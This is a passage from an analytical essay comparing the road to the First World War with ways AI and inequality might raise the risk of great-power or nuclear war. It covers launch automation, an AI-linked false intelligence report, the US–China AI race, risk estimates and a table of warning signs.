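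A government that expects to lose its missiles, even mistakenly, may be quicker to fire them in a crisis. It might also automate the decision to retaliate, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Automation makes a threat to retaliate easier to believe because no leader can lose their nerve and call it off, but this also prevents leaders from stopping a response to a false alarm.

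Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. If one of them withdrew that promise, that would be a clear sign of greater danger. Nuclear deterrence still allows smaller wars, such as the one India and Pakistan fought in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

### Memory, wealth and welfare

Leaders today know what two world wars did, whereas in 1914 the most recent wars between European great powers had been fairly short, and Prussia's victories in them had created the German Empire. But memory alone is a weak safeguard. Europe's leaders in 1939 remembered the First World War very well and still went to war, and hardly anyone now in power remembers the Second.

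A great-power war would also destroy more wealth. In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Alex de Waal puts technology companies at 30–40% of the value of the US stock market. Many of them need Taiwanese chips, so rich Americans could lose a great deal from a war over Taiwan even if the United States weren't bombed. This reduces political bias, because the rich would bear more of the losses. But bankers and industrialists also expected to lose from war in 1914, and the decision-makers didn't consult them. De Waal thinks the AI companies have much more influence over the US government, although he sees this mainly as a danger.

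Another difference is that rich countries now spend around a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, compared with a few per cent at most before 1914. This should reduce the anger that job losses cause, as the Liberal reforms may have done in Britain. But governments raise much of the money by taxing wages, so revenue could fall just as more people need help. Jacobs's survey suggests that money may not satisfy people who value work for other reasons.

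### Speed and the race for advanced AI

The July Crisis lasted five weeks, and leaders still felt that mobilization timetables left them too little time. A nuclear missile can cross the world in about half an hour, and AI could further shorten the time for decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

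A recent incident shows how this could happen. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly began to make plans, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials then found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

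One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have answered a boarding with protests or sanctions. People also caught the mistake in time. Still, the incident had nothing to do with inequality, and it brought two great powers closer to a clash than any documented effect of AI on jobs has.

Competition to build advanced AI could make such mistakes more likely, because each government would have a reason to use new systems before testing them properly. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of superintelligent AI. Racing makes the last danger worse by taking time and money away from safety research and making it harder for the two countries to cooperate. This danger had no counterpart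 before 1914, because the weapons of that period could not pursue goals of their own.

They doubt that China is currently racing, at least judging by its public behaviour. They note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry, and compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They cite Snyder, who described heavy industry playing a similar role in pre-war Germany. This may be the closest parallel between AI and the domestic politics of 1914. Such lobbying does not require angry voters, but it does require a few well-placed companies, which inequality may make more powerful.

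Talk of an AI race could also start one if China concludes that it has to compete. De Waal compares this with the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, which he calls a self-fulfilling cycle. By 1914, however, the army race worried German leaders more than the naval one.

Preventive war over AI would require leaders to take superintelligence seriously, and Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres while they seem harmless. That could change if one side's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage.

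### How large the danger is

Burdette and his co-authors think such fears are overstated. They consider six routes from AI to war: the distraction of an unhappy public, shifts in power that create opportunities for aggression, preventive wars, cheaper wars, accidents, and bad advice from AI systems. They conclude that none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and human oversight limits mistakes. De Waal quotes their view that decisions to start wars "are fundamentally about politics, not technology."

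De Waal accepts that this may be true but replies that any risk above zero is cause for alarm. That does not really answer Burdette and colleagues, because almost everything carries some risk. A better reply is that technology can change politics, as railways did when they made German generals fear the future. But Burdette and colleagues allow for this in their list. They disagree with Rendall and colleagues mainly about whether the usual restraints would survive a very rapid change in power, which nobody has been able to observe.

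Smaller wars could also draw in the great powers, as the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia did. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) break this process into four factors:

Risk = number of smaller wars × share with great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × share in which efforts to calm things down fail

If AI made leaders slightly worse at managing crises, the risk of great-power war could rise sharply. In an invented example, there are 60 smaller wars a year. Great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, dangerous escalation follows in 5% of those, and leaders fail to de-escalate 5% of the time. The yearly risk of great-power war is then 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%. If AI reduced leaders' success rate from 95% to 90%, the risk would double to 3%.

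The main evidence against a large risk is that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good management under constant pressure. Between 1977 and 1984, for example, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, and people had to rule out every one. The record also contains too few cases to show that the risk was tiny. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 2% chance of escalating, there was about a 45% chance that none would.

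They think AI is somewhat likely to make proxy wars more dangerous, but add that the increase "may be small". They are more confident that the danger would increase than about how much, and they do not estimate the total risk of great-power war. Their position is therefore closer to Burdette's than it first appears.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also expresses confidence that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. It notes that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists nevertheless set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever, partly because of AI in nuclear decisions. The clock reflects the judgement of an expert panel, so it is a poor measure of how much the risk has changed.

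None of these works estimates how much inequality would add to the danger. Only one of Burdette's six routes, the diversion of public anger, depends on upheaval at home, while the others could operate in a perfectly equal society.

### Signs to watch for

| Route | Condition before 1914 | Present state | Sign that the danger is growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses divide voters | Displaced workers could find factory jobs, and unions were growing | Total US employment is rising, but young graduates have fewer openings and unions are weak | Graduates earn less than earlier ones did, and strikes no longer stop production |
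| Governments defend the foreign assets of the rich | The rich in Britain, France and Germany owned large assets abroad | The United States is a net borrower but depends on Taiwan's chips | Governments promise to defend data centres and mines abroad |
| Leaders escape the costs of war | Small groups decided, while conscripts did the fighting | Small groups still decide, but nuclear war would threaten them too | Machines do more of the fighting, and presidents consult Congress less |
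| War distracts an unhappy public | Germany's chancellor expected war to bring revolution | No study yet links AI job losses to support for war | Governments blame a rival for job losses and issue ultimatums |
| Economic losers turn to force | Germany and Austria-Hungary could not match French financial pressure | Chip controls restrict China, but its industry is strong | Trade falls, stockpiles grow and officials say that time is short |
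| A declining state attacks early | Russia's railways threatened Germany's war plan | Nuclear weapons deter attack, but AI strength is hard to measure | The gap between American and Chinese AI widens, or a missile defence works |
| Speed causes a mistake | Mobilization timetables rushed decisions | Several governments promise human control of nuclear launches | Near misses become more common, or a government withdraws its promise |
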